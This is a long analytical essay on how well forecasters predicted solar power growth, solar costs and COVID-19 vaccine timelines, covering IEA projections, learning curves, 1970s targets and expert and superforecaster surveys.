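Some critics suspect the IEA of bias. Sven Teske, who reviewed its Outlooks from 2000 to 2020 for the University of Technology Sydney, sees signs that they consistently favoured futures that disturb the fossil-fuel industry as little as possible. His best evidence is that the Outlooks, besides underestimating solar, overestimated nuclear power and carbon capture at power stations. But old cost figures and cautious modellers could produce the same pattern without favouritism. On the other side, the National Center for Energy Analytics' *The Return of Realism in Global Oil Forecasts* criticises the 2024 edition for assuming that governments would achieve their goals for moving away from fossil fuels.

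The causes of these errors, whatever their mix, lasted from one edition to the next. Hoekstra's chart shows more than a dozen failed forecasts, all made by the same agency with much the same method. Anyone estimating how often technologies beat their forecasts should probably count them as one case.

### Scenarios and forecasts

The IEA responds to the chart by saying that its scenarios are not predictions. In Hoekstra's paraphrase, published in pv magazine USA's *Has the International Energy Agency finally improved at forecasting solar growth* (2020), a scenario assumes that governments keep current policies and add no new ones, and it is not the agency's problem if people treat it as a forecast. This is a critic's summary, but the logic is sound up to a point. Hoekstra objects that the reply would require governments to have added "loads of unplanned subsidies" every year, and in some years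 they didn't.

The agency also encouraged readers to treat its scenarios as forecasts, although it says they are not. In 2012 it called the New Policies Scenario "our central scenario", and the trade press took this to mean what the IEA realistically expected to happen. Governments and companies often base decisions on the Outlook. The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. accepts that scenarios are not forecasts but argues in *Hits and Misses* that they need some plausibility to be of practical use. By the mid-2010s it was not very plausible that the solar industry would stop growing the following year, since it had kept growing after every previous edition.

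More damagingly, the projections that the IEA did call forecasts were also too low. In November 2020, e-mc2.gr (2020) reported, the agency expected the world to add almost 107 GW of solar capacity that year, about 117 GW in 2021, and 130 GW a year from 2023 to 2025. PV Tech's *IEA upgrades renewables forecast as solar PV continues to break new records* put the 2020 total at almost 135 GW, so the forecast was a fifth too low with less than two months of the year left. The forecast for 2025 was too low by a factor of more than four and a half. The pandemic made 2020 unusually hard to predict, and Chinese developers were rushing to finish projects before their subsidies ran out. But neither of these explains the error for 2025, nor does the distinction between scenarios and forecasts. Six months after the November forecast, the IEA raised its forecast for wind and solar growth by a quarter,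 partly because more Chinese projects than expected were going ahead without subsidies.

Commercial forecasters did better, but they still underestimated solar growth. EuPD Research, a market research firm, had called the IEA's projections too low as early as 2011. In 2020, BloombergNEF expected total capacity of about 1,530 GW in 2025, while a straight line through that year's Stated Policies Scenario gives about 1,320 GW. The real total was well over 2,300 GW, since the world had 1,185 GW at the end of 2022 and added nearly 1,200 GW in 2024 and 2025 alone. A reader commenting on the pv magazine USA article, who found the agency's coal projections "pretty absurd", guessed that solar capacity would reach 1,200 GW by 2025, about half the real total.

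A few projections were too high. Greenpeace's most ambitious scenario had 844 GW of solar capacity in 2020, 9% above the real figure and much closer than the IEA's 481 GW. LUT University, where Lopez and his co-authors work, published a scenario in 2017 with 1,168 GW in 2020, about 50% above the real figure. LUT's scenario described a route to fully renewable electricity and was not a prediction of what governments would do. The IEA also defends its scenarios on the grounds that they are not predictions.

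### Extrapolating 27% a year

If the flat lines were so obviously wrong, one might think that a forecaster only had to extend the curve. The IEA considered doing this and argued against it in *Is exponential growth of solar PV the obvious conclusion?*, a commentary it published after the 2018 Outlook. The solar market had grown by 27% a year over the previous five years. Starting from the 97 GW that installers added in 2017, the extrapolation for any later year is

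additions = 97 × 1.27ⁿ

where n is the number of years after 2017. Growth at this rate doubles the market about every three years. The agency worked out that additions would pass 200 GW in 2020 and exceed 2,100 GW in 2030. The second figure is more than six times the capacity of all the power stations of every kind that the world built in 2015.

The IEA gave several reasons to doubt this would happen. Policy had been the main driver of growth, and the combined ambitions of the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and India required only about 70 GW of new solar a year. Much stronger government action on climate and air pollution would raise that only to about 120 GW. Low costs might not be enough either. Onshore wind power had kept getting cheaper, yet annual additions had fallen from 65 GW in 2015 to 44 GW in 2017. Solar panels also all produce at the same time of day, so the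 more of them a country has, the less its midday electricity is worth. The agency concluded that without a further push from governments the solar market "may stagnate or decline".

| Year | Extrapolation at 27% a year | Actual additions |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | About 200 GW | Almost 135 GW |
| 2025 | 656 GW | 605 GW (IEA) or 664 GW (SolarPower Europe) |
| 2026 | 834 GW | Roughly 610–650 GW expected |
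| 2030 | About 2,170 GW | |

In 2020 the extrapolation was almost 50% too high, so anyone checking then would have sided with the IEA. By 2025 it was close: 8% too high by the IEA's count and slightly too low by that of SolarPower Europe, an industry association. China alone added about 300 GW that year, more than double what the IEA had expected five of the world's largest markets to add together under strong climate policies.

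The close match in 2025 was partly luck. Growth averaged about 12% a year from 2017 to 2020 and then about 35% a year until 2025, rather than a steady 27%. The result also depends heavily on which past years are extended. According to the commentary, additions were 40 GW in 2014, and they grew by an average of 34% a year from then to 2017. Extending that rate gives more than 1,000 GW in 2025, which would have been much too high, but that error is still smaller than the error from a flat line at 97 GW. The IEA was right that nobody could be sure of 27% growth, but it had no good reason to treat zero growth as the cautious alternative.

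### The record to late 2026

The agency's projections have become much less conservative. In its 2024 Outlook, it projected that solar would become the world's largest source of electricity by 2033 (Evans and Viisainen, 2024, *Solar surge will send coal power tumbling by 2030, IEA data reveals*). Its short-term forecasts have improved too. In October 2025 the IEA expected nearly 600 GW of additions for the year, and the actual total was 605 GW.

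The IEA also made a rare downward revision that October, cutting its forecast of new renewable capacity up to 2030 by 248 GW, or 5%. Solar accounted for more than 70% of the cut, according to S&P Global (2025). The main reasons were that the Trump administration reversed support for wind and solar in the United States and that China changed its policy.

Installations will probably fall in 2026. BloombergNEF expected a dip of 0.9%, to 649 GW, which TaiyangNews' *Global Solar PV Installations Set For 1st Annual Decline In 2026* (2025) describes as the first annual decline in nearly two decades. SolarPower Europe expected a larger fall of 8%. In mid-2025 China stopped guaranteeing a price for solar electricity and made developers bid against each other. Developers hurried to finish projects before the change, and then the market slumped. Saur Energy's *Global solar additions set for first decline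 in 2026* quotes analysts at S&P Global, who forecast that China's additions would drop from about 300 GW to about 200 GW, more than the rest of the world could make up. The slump supports the IEA's long-standing argument that solar power depends on government decisions.

If 2026 turns out as these analysts expect, additions will again be well below the 27% curve. To return to it by 2030, the market would have to grow by at least about 35% a year for four straight years. Hardly anyone forecasts that, though Lopez and his co-authors expect annual additions to reach 1,000 GW before 2030 and perhaps 3,000 GW during the 2030s.

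Criticism of the IEA continued in November 2026, when *"Reality keeps surprising the IEA" when it comes to global solar growth* (Hannam, 2026) presented a chart from a new book on the agency's underestimates. Within days, the IEA forecast 3,600 GW of new solar capacity from 2026 to 2031, as reported in *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031* (Touriño Jacobo, 2026). That averages 600 GW a year over six years, almost exactly the amount installed in 2025. Like earlier IEA forecasts, this one is nearly flat, but this time the market has stopped growing, at least for a year.

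## Solar prices against forecasts

Forecasters who underestimated solar capacity mostly overestimated solar prices too. But the earliest price forecasts, which predate the capacity projections, were too low.

### The learning curve

In 1936 Theodore Wright described a regular relation between a product's cost and the total number of units that manufacturers have made. For many goods, each doubling of that total lowers the cost by roughly the same percentage. Forecasters call this Wright's law, the experience curve or the learning curve, and write it as

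cost = C₀ × (X / X₀)^(−b)

Here C₀ is the cost at some starting date, X₀ is everything made up to that date, X is everything made by a later date, and b sets how steeply the cost falls. When total output doubles, X / X₀ equals 2 and the new cost is 2^(−b) times the old one. The percentage fall per doubling is the learning rate:

learning rate = 1 − 2^(−b)

At a learning rate of 20%, b is about 0.32 and each doubling leaves 80% of the previous cost. Ten doublings leave 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of the starting cost, but they require a 1,024-fold increase in total output. Each doubling takes as much new production as all earlier production combined, which is 1 megawatt (MW) for an industry that has made 1 MW of panels and a million megawatts for one that has made a million.

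Wright's law doesn't include time, so a forecaster also needs to know how fast output will grow. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, put the average growth of solar energy at 44% a year over 30 years. At that rate, output doubles about every 1.9 years, and with a 20% learning rate the cost falls by about 11% a year. Solar's actual long-run rate was close to 10%. While growth is this steady, Wright's law is hard to tell apart from a generalised version of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year regardless of output. The two diverge when growth slows, because under Wright's law the fall in cost slows too.

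### What models and experts expected

Much of the climate policy advice that governments receive draws on integrated assessment models, computer models of the energy system and the economy used to find cheap ways to meet a climate target. Way and colleagues examined 2,905 projections from nine modelling teams of how fast the cost of building solar power systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projection was 2.6% a year and all were below 6%, but the cost actually fell by 15% a year. A system that cost $100 in 2010 cost about $20 in 2020, compared with about $77 under the average projection and at least $54 under any of them.

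All 2,905 projections came from one comparison project, so, like the IEA's successive Outlooks, they are closer to one piece of evidence than to thousands.

Models of this type often use Wright's law, but modellers limit its effect. Many of the models assume perfect foresight, so if panels get cheaper with volume, the modelled build-out is faster than any real industry could manage. Modellers therefore cap the rate of installation or set a floor cost, below which the price cannot fall. This precaution is sensible in principle, but real solar costs have repeatedly fallen through the floors. Way and colleagues know of no empirical evidence for floor costs and leave them out of their own forecasts. They also point out that the models did better on mature technologies such as fossil fuels.

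Asking experts directly worked no better. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) took the cost ranges that experts had given in past years for six energy technologies, including solar modules, wind power and nuclear electricity, and checked them against actual costs in 2019. They did the same with the ranges that Wright's law and Moore's law would have produced from the data of the time. The simple formulas' ranges contained the true cost much more often, and their central estimates were closer. Every method still underestimated progress for almost every technology, probably because policies and markets changed across the whole energy sector. The researchers cautioned in CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* that they had studied one period and a group of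 technologies whose costs tend to move together.

Social pressure may explain some of the experts' caution. Ajay Gambhir, who has reviewed cost-forecasting methods, told Quartz that experts "risk getting laughed out of the room" if they predict an 80% fall in ten years, even though solar had already had one.

Projections have come down since, but slowly. According to pv magazine, *Are we too pessimistic?* compared 150 scenarios from 40 studies of solar, wind and batteries and found that costs had already reached about half of the levels projected for 2050. In 2015 the US government's National Renewable Energy Laboratory expected electricity from large solar plants to cost $91 per megawatt-hour in 2050. By 2024 it had lowered that projection to $21. In *Clean technology cost projections* (2025), Vatankhah Ghadim, Haas and colleagues, including the IEA critic Christian Breyer of LUT University,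 compiled projections from 114 studies. They still describe many as overly pessimistic, especially those for solar and batteries.

### Extending the trend

Extending past cost trends might have produced better forecasts than elaborate models did. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) tested this method on 53 products, from transistors and solar modules to polystyrene and Japanese beer. For each product, they chose a past year, took the average annual change in cost over the previous five years, and extended it up to 20 years ahead. They repeated this for every possible starting year, which gave them 6,391 forecasts to compare with actual costs.

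They also worked out how large the errors should be. If costs follow a steady trend with random shocks, the expected squared error, in units of the product's own yearly variance, is

(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

where m is the number of past yearly changes used and τ is the number of years ahead. The term τ is there because random shocks accumulate. The term τ²/m is there because the forecaster has only estimated the trend, and a small mistake in the slope grows with distance. With five years of history, the typical error 20 years ahead is about nine times the error one year ahead. The real squared errors were roughly twice as large as this formula implies, because a good or bad year tends to spill over into the next. Once Farmer and Lafond allowed for that, the predicted errors matched the actual ones well.

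For these products, forecasts that simply extended the cost trend showed no significant bias in either direction at horizons of up to 11 years. Beyond that, they were slightly too optimistic, because costs fell a little more slowly than the trend implied. These results are evidence against the view that technologies in general progress faster than forecast.

Farmer and Lafond then applied the method to solar modules, which cost $0.82 per watt in 2013 and had been getting cheaper by about 10% a year since 1980. Their rounded figures imply a central estimate of about 15 cents per watt in 2030, in 2013 dollars, with a 95% range from about 2 cents to a little over a dollar. Although this range is wide, they put the chance that modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013 at only roughly 5%.

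Farmer and Lafond began their test with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen over the whole period, including crude oil and nuclear electricity. A forecaster at the start of the period couldn't have known which to drop. The results therefore show that falling costs tend to keep falling, but they don't help a forecaster identify which technologies will get cheaper. Way and colleagues think the vast majority of technologies have had roughly constant costs after inflation.

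*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that Wright's law, which uses data on production, predicted costs only slightly better than extending the trend through time, and that the two methods usually missed in the same direction. Way and colleagues tested Wright's law on past solar data, and most later costs fell within its 95% ranges. But they used the actual number of panels installed after each forecast date, which no forecaster would have had.

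A forecaster could have been badly wrong about how many solar panels people would install and still have been roughly right about the price. The IEA's 2012 capacity projection for 2035 was already too low by a factor of about four in 2025. Four times the capacity is two more doublings, which at a 20% learning rate lower the cost by a further 36%. Missing those doublings would have caused a substantial error in the price, but a much smaller one than the error in capacity.

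### The targets of the 1970s

Solar power's first planners were far too optimistic. In October 1973, as the Arab oil embargo began, specialists met at Cherry Hill, New Jersey, and recommended a target of $0.50 per watt for solar cells by 1985, with factories able to make 500 MW a year. In 1975 the American government gave the job to the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California, which had experience with solar-powered spacecraft. The project's final report, *Electricity from Photovoltaic Solar Cells* (Callaghan and McDonald, 1986), converts the price target to $1.07 in 1985 dollars. In the same dollars, panels fell from about $75 per watt in 1975 to about $5 in 1985, still nearly five times the target. American factories made about 8 MW that year.

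The final report nevertheless counts the price target as "very nearly met", on the grounds that a factory making 25 MW a year with the best available methods could have sold panels profitably at $1.45 per watt. But nobody had built such a factory, and the original aim had been panels that people could buy. The Department of Energy had dropped commercial readiness from the project's objectives in 1981 and left it to industry.

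In *The Jet Propulsion Laboratory Low-Cost Solar Array Project, 1974-1986*, Paul Maycock, who had run the federal solar cell programme, blames President Reagan's budget cuts for stopping a carefully planned move from research to commercial production. Adjusted for inflation, the project did receive only about half of what the Cherry Hill specialists had recommended.

Still, the target was ambitious even with full funding. The price had to fall 70-fold, from $75 to $1.07. At a 20% learning rate, that requires 19 doublings of total output, or about a 500,000-fold increase. Even 500 MW a year was only about 5,000 times what American companies made in 1975. Prices did fall faster than a 20% learning rate in those years, so the target wasn't absurd, but it assumed that the early pace would last and that customers would buy thousands of times as many panels while they were still expensive.

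The government's more ambitious 1978 plan aimed for $0.10–0.30 per watt by 1990, in 1975 dollars. It also aimed for an industry that by 2000 could provide about 50 GW of capacity and make 10–20 GW of panels a year. Consumer prices in the United States roughly quadrupled between 1975 and 2013, so the 2013 price of $0.82 was within the range set for 1990, about two decades late. A witness who told Congress in 1976 that solar would be competitive by 1986 later wrote on the website of the solar company Standard Solar that the forecast was "off by about 30 years".

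President Carter's goal for energy as a whole also failed. In June 1979, while dedicating a solar water heater on the White House roof, he said he wanted the nation to get 20% of its energy from the sun by the end of the century (Denzer, 2024, *Carter's Solar Energy Legacy*). His *Solar Energy Message to the Congress* (Carter, 1979) applied the goal more broadly to "solar and renewable resources", which included wood stoves, dams, windmills and alcohol made from crops. Even by that broader definition, the country was still far short in 2020, when hydroelectric, wind, solar and biomass sources supplied about 8% of American energy, according to Good Morning America.

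The Solar Lobby, a campaign group, wanted more, calling for 25% renewable energy by 2000. According to a 1978 forecast quoted in Denzer's *Solar Futures*, solar energy could meet a quarter of American needs by 2000 and well over half by 2020 if there was a strong national commitment. That commitment never came, so the forecast's defenders have much the same excuse as the IEA.

| Date | Forecast or target | What happened | Solar was |
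|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | $1.07 per watt by 1985 (1985 dollars) | About $5 | Late |
| 1978 | American industry making 10–20 GW a year in 2000 | The whole world installed less than 20 GW in 2010 | Late |
| 1979 | 20% of American energy from renewables by 2000 | About 8% in 2020 | Late |
| 2000 | 18 GW of solar capacity worldwide in 2020 | 773 GW | Early |
| 2014 | System costs falling 2.6% a year from 2010 to 2020 (average projection) | 15% a year | Early |

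The first three rows alone would put solar in the same class as fusion. Solar technology did not fundamentally change around 2000. The early dates came mostly from people who were building panels or campaigning for them, and the later ones from agencies and modellers who had seen earlier optimistic forecasts fail.

### What made panels cheaper

Research accounted for much of the early fall in solar prices. Typical panels converted about 5% of sunlight into electricity in 1975, and the best converted more than 15% a decade later. Tripling a panel's efficiency triples the power from the same area of glass and silicon, so each watt costs less. The JPL project also paid for cheaper ways to purify silicon, and for machines to connect the cells and assemble the panels.

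Reaching the JPL estimate of $1.45 per watt required no new invention, only a large factory. But investors wouldn't build one without customers, and there were few customers at $5. Subsidies created more. From 2000 Germany guaranteed owners of solar panels a high price for their electricity over 20 years, and other countries adopted similar schemes. Chinese companies built large factories to supply these buyers, and later to supply their own government's growing programme. They now make most of the world's panels. Buyers elsewhere benefited too. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026) tested forecasts for the parts of a solar project other than the panels, and found that costs in one country depend strongly on costs in others.

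It is hard to say how much each cause contributed. Costs fell as output rose, but falling costs also raise output, and Way and colleagues stress that experience does not itself lower costs but accompanies things that do, such as research and effort. RethinkX, a think tank, describes research on a case where output rose for reasons other than falling cost. Growth in total production explained about half of the fall in cost in that case, and unidentified factors that changed over time explained the rest. If solar is similar, subsidies that created demand lowered the price, but some of the fall would have happened without them.

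Short-term swings in the price of materials also affect solar prices. In 2021 polysilicon, the purified silicon in most panels, became so expensive that solar prices rose, and Gambhir suggested that they might be approaching a floor. Polysilicon prices then collapsed and solar prices plunged. According to pv magazine, none of the 40 studies had predicted the plunge.

In 1986 Callaghan and McDonald correctly recognized that solar power lacked investors willing to build factories making 20–25 MW a year. They expected the price barrier to fall, but wrote that it was difficult to predict how long investors would take to gain confidence. By 2010 forecasters had three decades of prices to work with. Way and colleagues cite a forecast from that year that used Wright's law to estimate solar costs in 2020 and was far more accurate than the energy models of the time. Confidence in such a forecast would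 still have been hard to justify, because module prices had risen well above their trend in the 2000s and future sales depended on governments.

The forecaster would also have had to choose the right technology. Nuclear power grew about as fast in the 1970s as solar did later, but the cost of nuclear electricity in the United States rose by a factor of two or three. Farmer and Lafond note that cost forecasts for American nuclear power were too low by about a factor of three for several decades. One clue in solar's favor might have been that panels are small, identical units. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method that Sievert and colleagues published in 2024. Experts rate how complex a design is and how much customers need it adapted, and researchers infer a learning rate from the ratings. The resulting cost ranges overlapped 83–100% with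 actual costs for solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power. This result is promising, but the researchers tested the method on only three technologies, and after the outcomes were known.

Engineers now apply the same curve to fusion. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) uses it for parts that manufacturers might make in quantity, such as magnet modules. Nobody has yet sold a fusion power plant, so the learning rates for whole plants are assumptions.

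## COVID-19 vaccines

Chinese scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus on 11 January 2020, and less than eleven months later British regulators authorised a vaccine that had succeeded in a large trial. Most of the groups that had forecast a date or a probability for such a vaccine expected it to take longer. But the officials and companies in charge of supply promised far more doses for 2020 than they delivered.

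### From genome to authorisation

According to *Fighting the War Against COVID-19 via Cell-Based Regenerative Medicine*, new vaccines take over ten years on average to develop, and even the accelerated Ebola vaccine took five. Before the COVID-19 vaccines, the fastest had been the mumps vaccine. The American microbiologist Maurice Hilleman took the virus from his daughter's throat in 1963, and regulators licensed the vaccine about four years later.

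| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 January 2020 | Chinese scientists publish the genome |
| 16 March | A first volunteer receives Moderna's vaccine |
| 15 May | The White House announces Operation Warp Speed |
| 27 July | Moderna and Pfizer begin their large trials |
| 9 November | Pfizer reports that its vaccine is more than 90% effective |
| 2 December | Britain authorises the Pfizer vaccine |
| 11 December | The United States authorises it for emergency use |
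| 21 December | The European Union grants a conditional marketing authorisation |
| 23 August 2021 | The United States grants full approval |

Russia and China had begun vaccinating some of their people months earlier, but without results from large trials.

Any of the last four dates could count as "approval". An emergency authorisation lets people receive a vaccine on less evidence than full approval requires. The European version is an ordinary licence that obliges the manufacturer to supply more data. A forecast can therefore look eight months more or less accurate depending on which kind of approval its wording covers.

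### The superforecasters

Good Judgment, a forecasting company, pays people it calls superforecasters, whom it has chosen for their record of accurate probability forecasts. According to Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting the COVID-19 Pandemic*, they qualified by finishing among the most accurate 1–2% in a series of government-funded tournaments between 2011 and 2015. Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, paid the company to publish forecasts about the pandemic. For one of them, the company asked when the United States would have distributed "enough doses of FDA-approved Covid-19 vaccine(s) to inoculate 25 million people". (The FDA, the Food and Drug Administration, is the American regulator.)

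Bloomberg Businessweek's *Covid-19 Vaccine Is a Long Way Off, Forecasters Say* reports the forecasts as of 25 May 2020. The superforecasters gave a 9% chance of reaching that level by the end of March 2021, 34% by the end of September 2021 and 63% by the end of March 2022, which left a 37% chance that it would happen later or never. A week earlier, they had given a 51% chance that it would take until at least April 2022.

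Some accounts give 5% instead of 9%. Saloni Dattani, a doctoral student and forecaster, wrote in UnHerd (2020) that superforecasters had put the chance at 5% in May. But in an earlier UnHerd article, published that August, Dattani dated the 5% to late April and gave the same threshold of 25 million people. Both figures therefore seem to be correct answers to the same question, given about a month apart. The probability rose to 49% by August, 70% in September and 98% in December.

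American vaccine deliveries passed 50 million doses in early February 2021, nearly two months before the deadline. That was enough for 25 million people under Good Judgment's rules for a later question about 100 million people, which counted emergency authorisations and required two doses per person for a two-dose vaccine. CIDRAP's *Biden's new COVID-19 goal* reports that by 18 March, Americans had received 100 million doses since President Biden took office.

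Forecasters often use the Brier score to measure how far off such probabilities were. It adds up the squared differences between the probability of each possible answer and what happened (1 for the answer that came true, 0 for the others), so 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. The forecast of 25 May gave 9%, 25%, 29% and 37% to four successive periods, and the first proved correct. Its score was

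(1 − 0.09)² + 0.25² + 0.29² + 0.37² = 1.11

Good Judgment's *COVID-19* (2022) treats a score above 0.6 as confidence in the wrong outcome. The company averages the daily scores over the life of a question, so the later forecasts would have improved the result considerably. The review gives no score for this question because it covers only nine of the company's more than 40 COVID questions, all nine about reopening schools, sport and travel. The superforecasters scored below 0.2 on eight of the nine. A footnote on media coverage lists Bloomberg's article about the 9% forecast.

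A single miss proves little, but Dattani asks whether the superforecasters should have expected the good news that later changed their minds. About 70% of the questions that a well-calibrated forecaster puts at 70% come true. If the forecaster starts a batch of questions at 5%, at most about one in fourteen can later reach 70%, because otherwise more than 5% of the batch would come true. The rise from April to September was therefore either quite bad luck or a sign that 5% had been too low.

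### Other forecasts of 2020

People who bet on the question were almost as cautious. *Will we have a COVID-19 vaccine this year?* (Kahn, 2020) reported in July that traders on Hypermind, a French prediction market, saw less than a one-in-three chance that the FDA would approve a vaccine that year. Traders on another market, Prediki, put the chance of mass production before January at one in five. Pictet, a Swiss asset manager, told clients that the chance of a vaccine by the end of the year was 80%, and Kahn took the markets' figures as a reason to doubt that estimate.

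Forecasters were still too cautious in autumn 2020. In October, users of the public forecasting site Metaculus gave a 27% chance that 10 million people would have received, by 1 March 2021, a vaccine shown to be more than 75% effective (*Will a SARS-CoV-2 vaccine candidate that has demonstrated an efficacy rate >75%*, 2020). The United States alone had vaccinated that many people by mid-January.

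The best-known official estimate was much closer. *A review of COVID-19 vaccines in development* (Sanicas, Sanicas and colleagues, 2020) repeats experts' estimate that a fast-tracked vaccine would take 12 to 18 months. Counting from the publication of the genome, that range runs from January to July 2021, so the vaccine arrived only about a month before the range began. Anthony Fauci, who led the American government's infectious disease institute, was more optimistic and said in late May 2020 that there was a "good chance" of a vaccine by the end of the year. *'Superforecasters' Are Making Eerily Accurate Predictions About COVID-19* (Law, 2020) quotes a superforecaster who found this unrealistic and expected a vaccine in mid-2021. At the start of May, John Bell, a professor of medicine at Oxford, had called the chances of a vaccine within the year "pretty good" (Krasny, 2020, *January?*).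 Fauci and Bell were right, though Bell's university was developing one of the vaccines.

### What vaccine experts expected

Between 23 June and 5 July 2020, researchers from McGill and Carnegie Mellon universities surveyed vaccine experts, mostly academics with an average of 25 years in the field. Of the 72 they approached, 28 replied. Each gave a best guess of when three milestones would be reached in the United States or Canada, and the soonest and latest dates they thought likely. Carnegie Mellon University's *McGill-CMU Study* (2020) gives the average answers.

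| Milestone | Soonest | Best guess | Latest | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results from a trial with at least 5,000 people | December 2020 | March 2021 | July 2021 | November 2020 |
| Vaccine available to those at highest risk | February 2021 | March/April 2021 | December 2021 | December 2020 |
| Vaccine available to the general public | June 2021 | September/October 2021 | July 2022 | April 2021 |

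All three events came before the experts' earliest date. On 15 March 2021, the White House's *Press Briefing by White House COVID-19 Response Team and Public Health Officials* (2021) gave 1 May as the deadline for opening vaccination to all adults, and every state had opened it by 19 April. The experts had also given a 40% chance that the first large trial would fail to show that its vaccine worked.

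The same team put these questions to about 2,000 members of the public. In *Relationship between lay and expert perceptions of COVID-19 vaccine development timelines*, Kane, Moyer and colleagues (2022) found that the typical American expected a vaccine to be generally available in August 2021, slightly earlier than the experts did. The public was less accurate about setbacks, putting the chance that the first large trial would fail at 55%.

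McDonnell, Van Exan and colleagues (2020) at the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, tried to improve on direct guesses with a simulation. For *COVID-19 Vaccine Predictions*, they listed the vaccines in development and how much funding each had. They then interviewed 16 experts, showed them how often past vaccines had passed each stage of testing, and asked how likely each type of COVID vaccine was to pass and how long it would take. They used these answers to run thousands of simulations and recorded when the first vaccine won approval in each.

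The model gave a 50% chance of approval by the end of April 2021 and 85% by the end of that year. Emergency authorisations didn't count, but conditional licences did, so the European decision of 21 December 2020 counted as approval. McDonnell and colleagues published their forecast in October 2020, when the leading trials were only weeks from a result. They were also too pessimistic about production, expecting that it would probably take more than a year to make enough vaccine for the world's 50 million medical staff. By early February 2021, people worldwide had received 100 million doses, although some of those were Chinese and Russian vaccines.

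### The study by McAndrew, Cambeiro and Besiroglu

The most detailed record of what informed people expected is *Aggregating human judgment probabilistic predictions of the safety, efficacy, and timing* (McAndrew, Cambeiro and Besiroglu, 2022), which is based on four monthly surveys run on Metaculus between June and September 2020. Ten experts in vaccines or infectious disease and 11 "trained forecasters" from the top 1% of the site's roughly 15,000 users took part in at least one survey. The surveys did not require a background in biology from the trained forecasters or forecasting experience from the experts.

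Participants drew a probability curve over the possible dates or values for each question. For the first few days they couldn't see each other's answers, and after that they could see the combined forecast and revise their own. To combine the curves, the researchers took a plain average, known as a linear pool:

pooled forecast = (f₁ + f₂ + … + f_M) / M

Here f₁ to f_M are the curves of the M people who answered. If one person gives December a 10% chance and another gives it 30%, the pooled chance is 20%. The pooled curve tends to be wide because it includes everyone's uncertainty. In July, the 80% range for the first approval in the United States or the European Union ran from October 2020 to July 2022.

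| Survey | Question | Pooled median | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | When a vaccine would show at least 70% efficacy | August 2021 | December 2020 |
| June | First approval in the US or EU | May 2021 | December 2020 |
| July | First approval in the US or EU | April 2021 | December 2020 |
| July | Approved vaccine given to more than 100,000 people | September 2021 | December 2020 |
| August | US emergency authorisation | February 2021 | December 2020 |
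| August | Efficacy of the first vaccine with emergency authorisation | 50% | 95% |
| September | US emergency authorisation | January 2021 | December 2020 |

McAndrew and his co-authors describe the forecast of FDA approval as accurate. That is fair for the forecast made in September, whose median was only about a month too late, but the large trials had already been running for two months by then. The median forecast in June for a first approval was about five months too late.

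The September forecast was also too early in one respect. *A consensus of probabilistic predictions by experts and trained forecasters*, a conference poster by McAndrew, Cambeiro and colleagues, gives October 2020 as the single most likely month for emergency authorisation. This is compatible with a median of January 2021 because the distribution had a long tail, with half of the probability in 2021 or later. The forecast came mainly from generalists, although people often call it the experts' forecast. *Consensus probabilistic predictions of the timing, efficacy, and safety*, McAndrew's slides for a talk on the project, shows that nine trained forecasters but only three experts took part in September.

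Politics may explain the early peak. After the August survey, President Trump said that a vaccine might be ready before the November election. Between the two surveys, the median for emergency authorisation moved about a month earlier, while the median for full approval moved more than three months later. Some participants may have thought the FDA might give in to pressure and authorise a weak vaccine in October.

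Their efficacy forecasts fit this reading. Efficacy is the percentage by which a vaccine reduces illness in a trial. The FDA had said it wouldn't approve a vaccine with an efficacy below 50%, yet in August the pool gave a 51% chance that the first vaccine with emergency authorisation would have an efficacy of 50% or less. Politics can't be the whole explanation, though. In July, when the researchers asked about vaccines of the type Pfizer and Moderna were making and didn't mention emergency use, the most likely efficacy in the forecast was only 65%. The forecast for Oxford's vaccine was much closer, with a median of 55% against an actual 61%.

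The researchers compared individuals using a log score, which rises with the probability a person assigned to the actual outcome. Trained forecasters did best on average, followed by the pools and then the experts, but the differences were not statistically significant. The pool of everyone's forecasts was neither the best nor the worst forecast on any question.

Dattani suspects that so many forecasters were too cautious because they started from the usual pace of vaccine development, which was the wrong guide in a pandemic, and relied on experts who were trying to manage expectations. McAndrew and his co-authors also suspect that their participants relied on the record of ordinary vaccines, which would mean they took an outside view with a misleading reference class.

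### Why development was fast

Much of the science was ready before the outbreak. A coronavirus uses its spike protein to enter human cells, and the protein changes shape in the process. Antibodies that recognise the original shape protect best, but the protein is too unstable to hold that shape for long. In 2017 American researchers working on MERS, a related disease, published a way to lock the spike in its original shape by changing two of its amino acids. Pfizer and Moderna used this change in their COVID vaccines.

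Both companies also used messenger RNA (mRNA), a molecule that carries instructions for making a protein. The vaccine delivers mRNA for the spike protein, the recipient's cells make the protein, and the immune system learns to attack it. Synthetic mRNA caused severe inflammation until Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman published a chemical fix in 2005. A company can adapt such a vaccine to a new virus mainly by changing the sequence. Moderna and government scientists settled on theirs two days after the genome was published. The eleven months were therefore the last stage of a project that had taken at least 15 years, and nobody could have made a vaccine that quickly in 2003 for SARS, an earlier coronavirus.

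Developers also overlapped steps they would normally take one at a time. A vaccine usually goes through a small safety trial, a medium-sized trial to choose the dose, and a trial with tens of thousands of people, with long pauses between them for analysis and fundraising. In 2020 companies prepared each trial before the previous one had finished, and Pfizer merged the last two. Regulators reviewed the data as it came in. *Quantitative Benefit–Risk Assessment of COVID-19 Vaccines Using the Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis* puts the average emergency review in the United States and Europe at 21 days.

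Operation Warp Speed, the American government's vaccine programme, started with almost $10 billion. It backed several vaccines of different types and paid companies to manufacture them before anyone knew whether they worked. The government would lose the money if a vaccine failed its trial, but doses of a successful vaccine would be ready at once. Moderna received another $472 million on the day its large trial began. Pfizer took no American government money for development, but the government agreed to pay almost $2 billion for 100 million doses once the vaccine was authorised.

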